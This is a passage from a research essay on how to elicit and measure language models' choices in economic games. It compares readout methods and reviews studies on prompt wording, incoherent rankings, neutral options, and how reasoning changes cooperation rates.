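Cappelletti and colleagues also compared prefilled answers with free text on three other tests and found similar accuracy. But two methods can be equally accurate and still disagree on many questions, so this doesn't show how much prefilling reduces the mismatch from 2024. The test questions also had correct answers, which most strategic choices don't. On a test of moral decisions, prefilling lowered Gemma 7B's accuracy from 77.5% to 64.3%.

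The objection applies less to Buchanan and Foster's experiment than to the 2024 studies. They prefilled the open-weight models' answers with "I choose Option", and five of the models then put more than 99% of their probability on the permitted letters, so those five were about to answer. It is still unknown how often the letters match what the same models would write without the prefilled opening.

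The wording of the opening also matters. "The correct option is" implies that one answer is right, while "I choose" is closer to neutral. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan et al., 2026) found that some frontier models notice or resist openings that argue against their preferences, although the openings it tested were much longer and more one-sided than "I choose". Some models don't support prefilling, and Anthropic's interface returns an error for those that don't. For closed models, Buchanan and Foster put "I choose Option" at the end of the user's prompt instead, which is a weaker cue because the model hasn't started its own reply.

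### Five readouts compared

Probabilities are only one way to turn a model's output into a recorded choice. *QSTN* (2025), a toolkit for giving questionnaires to language models, also supports replies limited to the permitted answers and free text that a model classifies afterwards. For a game with the answers J and F, the main possibilities are:

| Readout | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
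| First-token probability | Compare the probabilities of J and F at the start of the reply | The model may be about to write something else |
| Prefilled opening | Insert "I choose" and compare the probabilities after it | The opening may shift the choice, and some models don't accept one |
| Restricted output | Block every token that doesn't fit a permitted answer | It turns a refusal into a choice |
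| Parsed closing sentence | Ask for a last line such as "My choice is J" and search for it | It misses replies in any other format |
| Classified free text | Have a second model read the reply and record the choice | The second model makes its own mistakes |

Ahnert and colleagues made the largest direct comparison, with 32 million simulated survey answers from ten open-weight models. The models predicted how a described person would answer a political question. To test stability, the researchers reversed the order of the options and switched between letters and full wording, then measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

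For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.32 with probabilities after the opening "My answer is", compared with 0.74 with restricted output and 0.76 with classified free text. Restricted output also matched the real respondents' answers best in three of the four surveys. Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities for this purpose.

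These results are stronger evidence against the readout than against immediate answers. Under restricted output, the model filled in a form with only an answer field and wrote no reasoning first. Agreement was slightly lower, at 0.69, when the form had a reasoning field before the answer, so immediate answers can be about as stable as answers drawn from longer text. The researchers also took each probability reading from one order at a time, without correcting for position. That correction might have improved agreement considerably.

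Restricted output is now easy to get from some closed models. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that the software constrains which tokens the model can generate, so the reply always fits the required format. Its current version shows the feature with Claude Opus 5.5. The feature gives a valid choice every time but not the probability of that choice, so measuring a gap still takes repeated sampling.

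When a model reasons before it answers, researchers can realistically read its choice either by parsing a fixed closing sentence or by using a classifier. Parsing takes little compute and anyone can check it, but it depends on the model following the format. In the 2024 study of opinion questions, Wang and colleagues found that simple text matching identified the right answer in only 55% of free-text replies. A small language model did worse, at 35%, until they gave it examples. After training on 1,000 labelled replies, it reached 99%. Matching should be much more accurate than 55% when the reply ends with a fixed sentence. A classifier needs to be checked against human labels before use, so the closing sentence is safer when that isn't practical.

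### Counting refusals and invalid replies

Suppose 40 replies contain 18 J, 12 F and 10 refusals. J's share is 60% of the valid replies and 45% of all replies. If the model had answered every time, the share could have been anywhere from 45% to 70%. Repeating the question until the model gives a valid answer still produces about 60%, and it also hides the refusals.

Restricting a model's output to the permitted answers can also hide refusals. If a model assigns a probability of 0.06 to J, 0.04 to F and 0.90 to the start of a refusal, restricting it to the two letters produces J 60% of the time. A model with probabilities of 0.60 for J and 0.40 for F gives the same result. To distinguish the two models, the researcher has to record the total probability of the permitted answers before the restriction, which is Buchanan and Foster's completeness score.

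The right way to count invalid replies depends on the task. Ahnert and colleagues counted them as incorrect, which is reasonable when the task is to predict a known answer. In a game, that rule would record a refusal as a choice of the worse action. Buchanan and Foster left invalid replies out of their estimates and reported their frequency separately, which suits games better. Reports should give this frequency for each order and label, because a difference in refusal rates between versions will distort the comparison.

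Refusals also differ from other replies that make no choice. In their follow-up, Wang and colleagues gave their classifier separate labels for a refusal, "I do not know" and a claim that no option was correct. A classifier for games needs one more label, for replies such as "I would flip a coin". That is the equilibrium strategy in matching pennies, so counting it as invalid would discard the best answer the model could give.

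## The case that the way of asking makes the choice

A model that has no preference between J and F will still pick one if the prompt permits only those two answers. The third and most sceptical view holds that this problem is general, and that models have no single underlying choice for a better method to uncover. A result such as "the model picks Stag 70% of the time" therefore describes a model together with an elicitation protocol. Another protocol may give 40% without either figure being the true one.

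Psychologists have made a similar argument about people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper about the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots, reviews some of this research. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described how people may choose A over B directly but rate B higher on a numerical scale. Slovic later argued that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever considerations seem relevant. The paper warns against confusing this with having no preference or with following an irrelevant cue, such as the wording or the order. Counterbalancing can average out an order effect, but it can't create a preference if there isn't one.

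### The same question in other words

In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had a model paraphrase the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" until they had 50 versions. They used each version on 200 pairs each of first names, numbers and fictional cities, always in both orders. For each version, they measured how often a certain kind of option won, such as the name that comes first alphabetically.

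With 400 comparisons per paraphrase, chance alone would give these win rates a standard deviation of at most about 2.5 percentage points. The spread for Gemini 2.5 Flash was significantly wider than chance in all 21 distributions tested, and some preferences reversed. One outlier paraphrase asked which option the model "would put first", and the model answered by alphabetical order. Another began "Please identify your preferred option", which gives no obvious reason to expect a different result from the rest.

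Larger changes to the prompt have larger effects. *PriceBench* (2026) tests models as booking agents and estimates how many dollars they will pay for quality. The estimate for Phi-4 Mini fell from $1,020 to $147 when the model reasoned before answering. A short description of the client raised the estimate for Gemma 2 9B from $70 to $215. Reasoning lowered the estimate in all five models tested with it, and the client description raised it in all six. The benchmark presented the options in both orders, so option order can't be the cause.

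The range of permitted answers can also affect what a model chooses. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, gave four models five decisions from economic games, including how much money to share with a stranger. Having the models pick from a list of 21 amounts, instead of choosing a number freely, significantly changed their answers in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open-weight models, so current models may be less sensitive.

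The closest parallel to the human reversals comes from Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They described a person's tastes to a model and asked about money in two ways. Suppose the model answers that the person would pay up to $300 for one flight and $380 for another. If both flights have the same listed price, the second should be able to rise by $80 before the person stops caring which one they get. Ford and colleagues asked for that second figure directly and checked whether it matched. They treated each answer as a sum:

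answer = what the best-fitting dollar values imply + lasting discrepancy + random noise

Repeating a question many times averages out the noise and can give a precise answer, but a logically equivalent question may still get a contradictory one. Across six models and three kinds of purchase, large discrepancies remained, particularly between the two types of question. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so these results don't show directly what a model would choose for itself.

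### Letting the model decline to choose

A model's *stated* preference is what it endorses in the abstract, and its *revealed* preference is what its choices in concrete situations imply. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the two agree in 24 models, and how much the agreement depends on whether a model may decline to choose.

For the stated preferences, they took 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and asked each model which of two should take priority when they conflict. For the revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system, for example one monitoring a clinical trial, must take one of two actions. Each action serves certain values, and choosing it counts as a win for them. This gave two rankings of the 16 values for every model. The rank correlation between the two rankings is 1 if they are identical, 0 if unrelated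 and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

In some versions the model had to pick a side. In others it could also answer that the two were equal or that it depended.

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Very different from model to model; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
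| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When models could give a neutral answer about their stated preferences, they did so in 48.2% to 100% of cases. In the dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still mostly chose an action, while versions of a small Mistral model were neutral almost every time. A forced choice would have recorded a preference in all of these cases.

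This supports the third view, since two extra lines in a prompt decide whether a model's stated values appear to predict its behaviour well or not at all. But part of the swing comes from how Mahajan and colleagues built the rankings, which leave out neutral replies. Their design has 1,200 stated questions, and each value appears in 150 of them. At a neutrality rate of 48.2%, about 78 decisive answers remain per value. At 95%, only seven or eight remain, and a ranking built on so few will correlate poorly with anything. The drop in the last row may therefore be due to having too few answers to rank.

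The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 is also consistent with the opposite view. If a model has a few strong priorities and many near-ties, forcing it to settle the ties adds noise, and letting it pass on them makes the priorities easier to see. Varying the position and letter of the neutral answers would help with both readings. They were always options C and D, so a model that tends to pick late options or particular letters could appear neutral.

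Leaving out neutral replies can mislead in a game as well. Suppose a model that is forced to choose gives 58 J and 42 F in 100 replies, but with a neutral option gives 22 J, 9 F and 69 neutral replies. J's share of the non-neutral replies rises from 58% to 71%, even though the number of J replies falls from 58 to 22. A player in a real game usually has to act, so the neutral version can't replace the forced one, but running it separately shows how much of the 58% reflects weak preferences. In the Stag Hunt, the neutral reply "it depends on the other player" is also correct.

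### Making one option better

Another approach is to vary the options and leave the question alone. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a slightly better state of affairs than the one before, as in a series that runs from owning a poor generator to owning an excellent one. They compared every step with 30 fixed statements on other subjects, 20 times each, at a temperature of 0 and with the order balanced. If a model prefers a mediocre generator to some alternative, it should also prefer an excellent one. Its win rates against that alternative should therefore never fall:

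p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

With 100 ladders, each model produced 3,000 such curves. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the curves passed, ranging from 10.1% for a base version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The models could tell which steps were better. When they had to choose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

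Six models ran both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Curves that never fall: without reasoning | With reasoning | Curves with a significant trend: without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
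| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes preferences more coherent and matters more than model size. The first two columns mostly support this, with GLM-4.5 as the exception. The last two give reason for some caution. A perfectly flat curve also passes the test, because it never falls, and reasoning reduced the share of curves with a detectable trend in all six models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models that choose the same side at every step of the ladder. This can be sensible if the alternative is terrible, but a model that ignored the ladder entirely would score just as well.

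The test is also strict in one respect, since one small dip fails a whole curve. The base version of GLM-4.5 was the only model whose preferences came from token probabilities, where even a tiny dip registers, and this probably explains much of its 10.1%. A smooth non-falling curve fitted its results very well (R² = 0.964). So these models do respond to improvements in an option, and the failures are mostly local. The study still gives the third view some support, because single answers were usually decisive, with win rates near 0 or 1, but were inconsistent with each other. This means that even twenty identical replies to one prompt are weak evidence of how a model will answer a similar prompt.

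Akata and colleagues ran a similar test in a game when they shifted the payoffs in Battle of the Sexes step by step.

### Several rankings in one model

Suppose a model ranks three options in the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B the remaining third. Each ranking is consistent, but A beats B in two of the three rankings, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so the combined choices form a cycle. Condorcet described this paradox in the 18th century for groups of voters. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that it also happens inside a single model.

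Seven open-weight models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car, which US city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. The comparisons used four wordings, both orders and random names for the options. If one ranking plus independent noise produced the choices, then whenever A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule far more often than chance would explain, and they still did so when the wording and order were fixed. For example, gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

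Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of rankings:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))]

The model uses ranking k with probability πₖ. It then picks at random with probability αₖ, and otherwise compares the two items' scores θ in that ranking. The mixture was fitted to four fifths of the pairs and used to predict the rest, to guard against a good fit due only to extra parameters. In most cases it did at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the sacrifice and half-life questions.

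The number of rankings needed varied widely by model and task. Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking on every task except the jokes, where it needed about three. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five on the sacrifice questions, though the method allowed at most five and was unreliable at that number in tests with artificial data. One ranking was enough in nine of the 28 combinations of model and task.

Models also had several rankings in the factual tasks, so each ranking shouldn't be treated as a separate set of values. DeepSeek-R1, for example, placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the dominant one. On such questions, having several rankings means that the model is confused about particular items. Related noise can also break the rule, even when a model has only one ranking. A model might be offered a trip to Paris, the same trip with an extra dollar, and a trip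 to Rome. It might take the extra dollar every time, yet choose either Paris trip over Rome only 55% of the time. The rule requires it to choose Paris with the dollar over Rome 100% of the time. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate related noise from several rankings, although related noise is a much less likely explanation for full circles like the one above.

The study is strong evidence against the view that a model has a single underlying choice and that its answers vary only because of noise. It is weaker evidence that the protocol determines the choice, because the inconsistencies persisted when the protocol stayed the same. At least some models can produce more than one ranking even when the prompt is fixed.

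### The reply: choices are predictable

One set of a model's answers helps a lot in predicting the next, which shouldn't happen if preferences came into being only when someone asked. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people from one country or another. They fitted a utility to each outcome and used these to predict choices left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject.

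Some of this success may be because three of the four subjects involved numbers of lives, and a model that always saved more lives would be easy to predict. The fourth subject, policy proposals, had no such pattern built in, and accuracy there was still 92.1%.

This is compatible with the findings of Chawla and colleagues. Predicting the winner of a pair is easier than predicting how often it wins, and a single ranking can get most winners right even if its errors form a pattern.

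Some preferences also stay much the same when the wording changes. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), four large models ranked films similarly under several phrasings of "which is better", with average correlations between 0.843 and 0.884. When the question was which film to recommend to a general audience, the correlation with the other rankings fell to about 0.3. That drop is reasonable, because people also recommend films they don't much like themselves. Blumer and colleagues found regularities that held across models as well as prompts. All five models in their main comparison favoured larger numbers, choosing them 70% to 79% of the time.

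This reply has a large gap, because Zhou and Ackerman took their held-out choices from the same protocol as the choices they used for fitting. High accuracy therefore shows that a model answers one kind of question consistently. Most defenders of the third view would accept that, but they deny that the answers carry over to another kind of question.

### Preferred outcomes as rewards

Zhou and Ackerman's main experiment tests whether models work harder to bring about outcomes they rank highly, as they should if they really want them. They gave the models four writing tasks: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other,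 from the bottom third. A panel of three language models then judged which text was better, without seeing the promise.

| Prompt | Compared with | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome as the reward | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a special effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome as the reward | No outcome | 40.5% |

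The preferred rewards made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but the direct appeal improved the writing in 25 of them. So the models could produce better work and the judges could detect it. Letting the models reason, which Zhou and Ackerman tried on the essays, didn't change the result, nor did a larger gap in utility between the two rewards. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than a prompt with nothing at stake.

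Zhou and Ackerman conclude that rankings of this kind don't reveal desires that motivate a model. Their evidence is convincing for effort on writing tasks, but they did not test the latest frontier models, and a preference can show in ways other than effort. Developers train assistants to do a task well because the user asked, so a model might ignore a prize and still choose consistently between outcomes when the decision is its own. In a strategic game the choice is the behaviour, so a preference doesn't also have to make the model work harder. The result does rule out the common practice of measuring a ranking in one setting and assuming that it governs the model in all the others.

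### One-shot tests compared with games

The most direct comparison for strategic choices comes from Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They gave Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 a set of 15 one-shot tests, most of them developed by economists and psychologists to measure generosity, dislike of inequality and concern for the environment. The models also played three games of one to five rounds. In the first, two players could pay into a common fund that returned more to the pair than they put in. In the second, they risked a loss if they paid in too little, and in the third they drew on a shared resource that could collapse.

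To compare the two settings, Abels and colleagues described both with one formula:

U = {m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE} / 10

X and Y are the model's and the partner's earnings, and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and e measure how much money, inequality and the environment matter, and a is the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's earnings. If putting a token into the common fund returns 0.6 to the model and 0.8 to its partner, the model loses 0.4 and the partner gains 0.8. When only money matters, contributing is then worthwhile if a is above one third.

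A selfish-looking choice can come from a mistake rather than a lack of generosity, so they estimated the weights together with several kinds of imperfect play. These included looking only one round ahead, repeating the last move and choosing at random.

With no instructions about what to value, all three models had an a of about one half in the tests, meaning they cared as much about the partner's money as their own, but a was close to zero in all three games. The weight on the environment was also high in the tests and lower in the games, while inequality mattered little in either. Abels and colleagues then used the test results to predict play in the final round, when there are no later rounds to plan for. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted.

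Agreement was better when the prompt told the models what to value. Across 23 descriptions, from purely selfish to purely environmental, the estimated weights correlated with the instructions at 0.83 in the tests and 0.87 to 0.92 in the games. The exact weights still depended on the setting. A model told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.95 in the tests, 0.99 in the game with the risk of loss and 0.42 in the game with the shared resource.

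Results from the games agreed better with each other than with results from the tests. Weights and habits estimated from one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the model followed its instructions perfectly. So they do carry over to some extent, but only between similar situations. The model may have shown little generosity in the games because the prompt specified the rule its partner was following, and a model has little reason to give money to a partner that behaves like a program.

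### Predicting a new protocol

The two sides make different predictions about a prompt that nobody has tried yet. Write d for the log-odds that a model chooses to cooperate, which is the logit gap when it answers with one of two letters. For model i under protocol k:

d(i, k) = model effect(i) + protocol effect(k) + combination effect(i, k)

Someone who thinks models have real preferences expects the last term to be small. A new prompt may make every model more cautious, but by about the same amount, and a few test runs are enough to measure the shift. If two models cooperate 70% and 40% of the time under one prompt, they might cooperate 50% and 22% of the time under another. On the third view, the last term is large. The new rates might just as well be 30% and 60%, and the only way to find out is to run the prompt.

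Some changes in how a question is asked shift all models the same way, while others affect models differently. In PriceBench, the client description and the reasoning instruction each shifted all the models' choices in the same direction. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that translating 18 dilemmas into English shifted eight models' choice rates by about 20 percentage points on average and reversed between two and six choices per model, but left the relations between models intact. However, reasoning made GPT-5.4's choices more consistent with one another and GLM-4.5's less so, and the neutral options stopped some models from expressing a preference while hardly affecting others. A claim that one model is more cooperative than another is therefore safer than a claim that it cooperates 70% of the time, but a single prompt is not enough to support either.

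The fairest test would hold back whole protocols instead of individual questions. An experimenter could fit a model's preferences to eight wordings and predict its choices under a ninth, then compare the prediction error with how much the model's choices vary when one wording is repeated. Abels and colleagues came close to this when they measured transfer between games, but they used only one wording for each game.

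Until such tests are common, readers can judge a result only if the study reports the full prompt, with any system message and reasoning setting, and every variation the researchers tried, including any that gave awkward results. The study should also report the spread across those variations next to the average. Suppose 12 wordings, with 100 replies each, give an average cooperation rate of 60%. Treating the replies as 1,200 independent ones gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But if the rates for the individual wordings have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin for the average is about 10 points, and the margin for predicting the rate under one new wording is about 34 points.

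Studies should also count both neutral and invalid replies for each version. Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 published experiments that gave language models economic or psychological tasks, and found that only four reported how many replies were invalid.

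## Does reasoning steady a choice or replace it?

If a model already has a preference and reasoning only removes noise, the model should favour the same action after reasoning as before, and choose it more often. For example, a model that picks J in 60% of its immediate answers might pick it in 90% of its reasoned ones. If it instead picks J in only 20% of its reasoned answers, its favoured action has changed, and the immediate and reasoned protocols are measuring different things.

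Sampling noise can't explain such a change. Changing the temperature moves the rate towards or away from 50%, but the rate crosses 50% only if the logit gap between J and F changes sign, which means the model now gives F a higher probability than J.

Researchers need to counterbalance the order of the options in this test, because reasoning can also weaken a position bias that made one action look like the model's favourite. A changed choice may be an improvement, since reasoning can correct a misread payoff.

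### From constant cooperation to defection

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos made this comparison with four open models, all well behind today's best: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. In each game, a model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself, with all earlier moves listed in the prompt. The researchers instructed each copy to maximise its own total payoff over many rounds. They ran each game at a temperature of 0.7, 15 times with the smallest model and 10 times with the others. They used the three prompt endings described earlier: direct (one word only), chain-of-thought (think step by step first) and scratchpad (private reasoning allowed).

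They measured how far play was from a Nash equilibrium by taking the share of rounds each player spent on each action and finding the straight-line distance to the nearest equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the only one-round equilibrium is mutual defection, this reduces to:

d = √(2(a² + b²))

Here a and b are the two players' cooperation rates. The distance is 0 if both always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. The table gives each model's average distance in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the standard deviation between runs.

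| Model | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.04 ± 0.05 | 0.43 ± 0.10 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.93 ± 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 0.44 ± 0.75 | 0.84 ± 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 0.29 ± 0.29 | 1.34 ± 0.54 |

The three larger models cooperated in every round when they answered directly, so their choices had no variation for reasoning to reduce. With chain-of-thought, Llama-3-70B defected almost every time and the two Qwen models defected in most rounds. Reasoning replaced the choice in all three models and also made the two Qwen models less steady. Qwen2.5-32B's average of 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.75, suggests that most of its runs ended close to mutual defection while a few stayed mostly cooperative.

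The two reasoning prompts also gave different results. Llama-3-70B had an average distance of 0.00 with chain-of-thought and 0.93 with the scratchpad. The promise of privacy may have affected the result, or the model may sometimes have skipped the optional reasoning and answered immediately. Either way, this model has no single "reasoned answer" that researchers could treat as its real choice.

Being closer to equilibrium didn't necessarily make the reasoned answers better. Two copies that cooperate for 50 rounds earn 150 points each, while two that defect earn 50. Mutual cooperation can also be an equilibrium in a repeated game with no known end, and the prompts didn't say how many rounds there would be. By the goal in the instructions, Llama-3-70B did three times as well without reasoning.

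It is also unclear how much of the defection came from the models' own reasoning, because the game description included the words "Nash: both defect". Lekeas and Stamatopoulos later removed this hint and found little change, but they tested only direct answers. A model that reasons at length has more opportunity to follow the hint.

In the coordination games, reasoning mostly made play less regular. All four models settled on one equilibrium of the Stag Hunt when they answered directly, with distances of 0.01 or less. Llama-3-8B's distance rose to 0.29 with chain-of-thought and 0.54 with the scratchpad. In Battle of the Sexes, most pairs chose the Opera in nearly every direct round, which player A preferred and which was listed first. With reasoning, player B began to insist on Football, and several pairs coordinated less often. Qwen2.5-32B was the exception, as its distance fell from 0.30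 to 0.03 with chain-of-thought.

### Cooperation that depended on a word

To find out where the cooperation came from, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens, which calculates logits from the output of earlier layers as well as the last. This shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. They used 50 Prisoner's Dilemma prompts with invented histories in which both players had kept defecting, and compared only the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect".

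The first 24 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers favoured defecting. The probability of cooperating then rose sharply to 0.95 at the second-to-last layer, before falling to 0.39 at the last. In Llama-3-70B, it rose similarly to 0.97 but was still 0.82 at the end. In Qwen2.5-72B, it fell as low as 0.13 in the middle layers, jumped to 0.97 near the end and finished at 0.59.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that the size of the final correction matches how the models play with chain-of-thought. Their argument depends on misreading Llama-3-70B's chain-of-thought distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, when it means constant defection. The final probabilities fit the direct answers better, since the model below 0.5 defected and the two above 0.5 cooperated. This is expected because the researchers took these readings before the model had written any reasoning.

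Readings from the middle of a network are only suggestive, because training doesn't prepare those layers to produce an answer. The researchers therefore also isolated one pattern of activity at layer 22 of Llama-3-8B and varied its strength directly, without changing the prompt. As they increased it, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0 to 0.925. This is good evidence that the pattern affects the choice in that model, although when they repeated the extraction on new prompts, they got a different pattern that had little effect.

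They then changed the wording of the Prisoner's Dilemma in stages, keeping its structure the same. The table gives the share of rounds in which player A cooperated when answering directly.

| Version | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without the equilibrium hint | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Without the game's name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
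| Without the name, payoffs doubled plus 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models kept cooperating under every change except the change of labels. The late surge in Llama-3-8B's layers also disappeared when the actions were labeled Circle and Square. In six randomly generated social dilemmas with these neutral labels, the three larger models chose the cooperative action between 0% and 39% of the time.

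A model can therefore give a perfectly stable answer that depends on a word in the prompt and not on the payoffs. Llama-3-70B cooperated in all 500 rounds of the original game (ten runs of 50), which would give it a perfect score for decisiveness. It also passed a test of sensible responses to payoffs, because its choice stayed the same when every payoff was doubled and increased by 1, which makes no strategic difference. The problem showed only when the labels changed. Llama-3-8B's steady defection was no better evidence of strategic skill, since the model cooperated in half the rounds once the prompt no longer named the game.

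### Reasoning about the wrong payoffs

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested the new wordings only with direct answers. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) varied both the wording and the reasoning. Ong gave GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, two models from 2024, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs in years of prison and recorded their first move. A flipped version swapped the consequences of "cooperate" and "defect", so mutual defection meant one year each and mutual cooperation three. A model that chose by consequences and never chose "defect" in the standard game would always choose it in the flipped one.

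The table shows how often GPT-4o chose "defect", or the neutral label Y that stood for it.

| Wording | Reasoning | Standard payoffs | Flipped payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game named | No | 0% | 0% |
| Game named | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Name removed, "cooperate" and "defect" kept | No | 0% | 70% |
| Name removed, "cooperate" and "defect" kept | Yes | 0% | 35% |
| Neutral: X and Y, losses in dollars | No | 25% | 70% |
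| Neutral: X and Y, losses in dollars | Yes | 5% | 100% |

When the prompt named the game, GPT-4o did not switch its choice to match the flipped payoffs, whether or not it reasoned. With the name removed but the game still recognisable, an instruction to reason replaced the model's favoured choice, lowering the rate of correct switches from 70% to 35%. With neutral wording, the same instruction steadied that choice, raising the rate from 70% to 100%.

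Ong's extracts from the reasoning suggest why. GPT-4o recognised the unnamed game as a Prisoner's Dilemma and got some of the new payoffs right, but it still wrote that a lone defector would go free, as in the standard version, when in the flipped game that player serves five years. Reasoning gave the model more opportunity to recall what it had learned about the standard version, and it then based its decision on the wrong facts.

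Each percentage comes from only 20 runs. If reasoning had no effect, a gap as large as 70% against 35% would occur about once in 18 comparisons, and one as large as 70% against 100% about once in 50. Mistral-Nemo's results also give little support for a general rule. Under neutral wording with flipped payoffs, it switched 90% of the time without reasoning and 75% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ong's results are best read as an example of how reasoning can go wrong, since newer models may interpret altered payoffs more accurately.

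### Do models cooperate less when they reason?

Two studies from 2025 reported that reasoning pushes models towards selfish choices. Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* is named after a study that found people who decided quickly tended to be more generous. Li and Shirado started with a public goods game, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma for groups. Each of four players has 100 points and can keep them or put them into a common fund, which doubles all contributions and splits the total equally. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of those 100 points, but if all four contribute, each ends up with 200.

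GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered without reasoning. When Li and Shirado had it write a fixed number of reasoning steps before answering, contributions fell sharply at five or six steps, and at 15 steps it contributed 33% of the time. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut contributions by 57.7%. These comparisons are within one model, so differences in training can't explain the drops.

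One of the reported five-step chains helps to explain the drop. GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked through the consequences of each action, compared them, and finally considered how to "ensure self-interest". The prompt contained no instruction to be selfish. It described the payoffs and called everything else, including the preferable strategy, uncertain. A model needs a goal before it can calculate which action is better, and GPT-4o seems to have assumed that it should maximise its own points. If so, its answer depended on that assumption as well as on the arithmetic, and a prompt that stated a goal could have produced a different answer.

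Li and Shirado also compared models with and without built-in reasoning, using 100 trials for each game. In the dictator game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give a partner who has none.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Cooperated, Prisoner's Dilemma | Contributed, public goods game | Average gift, dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50 → 42 |
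| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47 → 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49 → 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41 → 32 |

In the OpenAI and Google pairs, the reasoning model preferred the opposite choice from the non-reasoning model in both of the first two games. DeepSeek's non-reasoning model already preferred to defect, and its reasoning model did so more consistently, as we would expect if reasoning only removed noise. Claude hardly changed in these games. Claude's is the only pair in which the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, so the largest drops in the table come from comparisons that mix reasoning with other differences in training.

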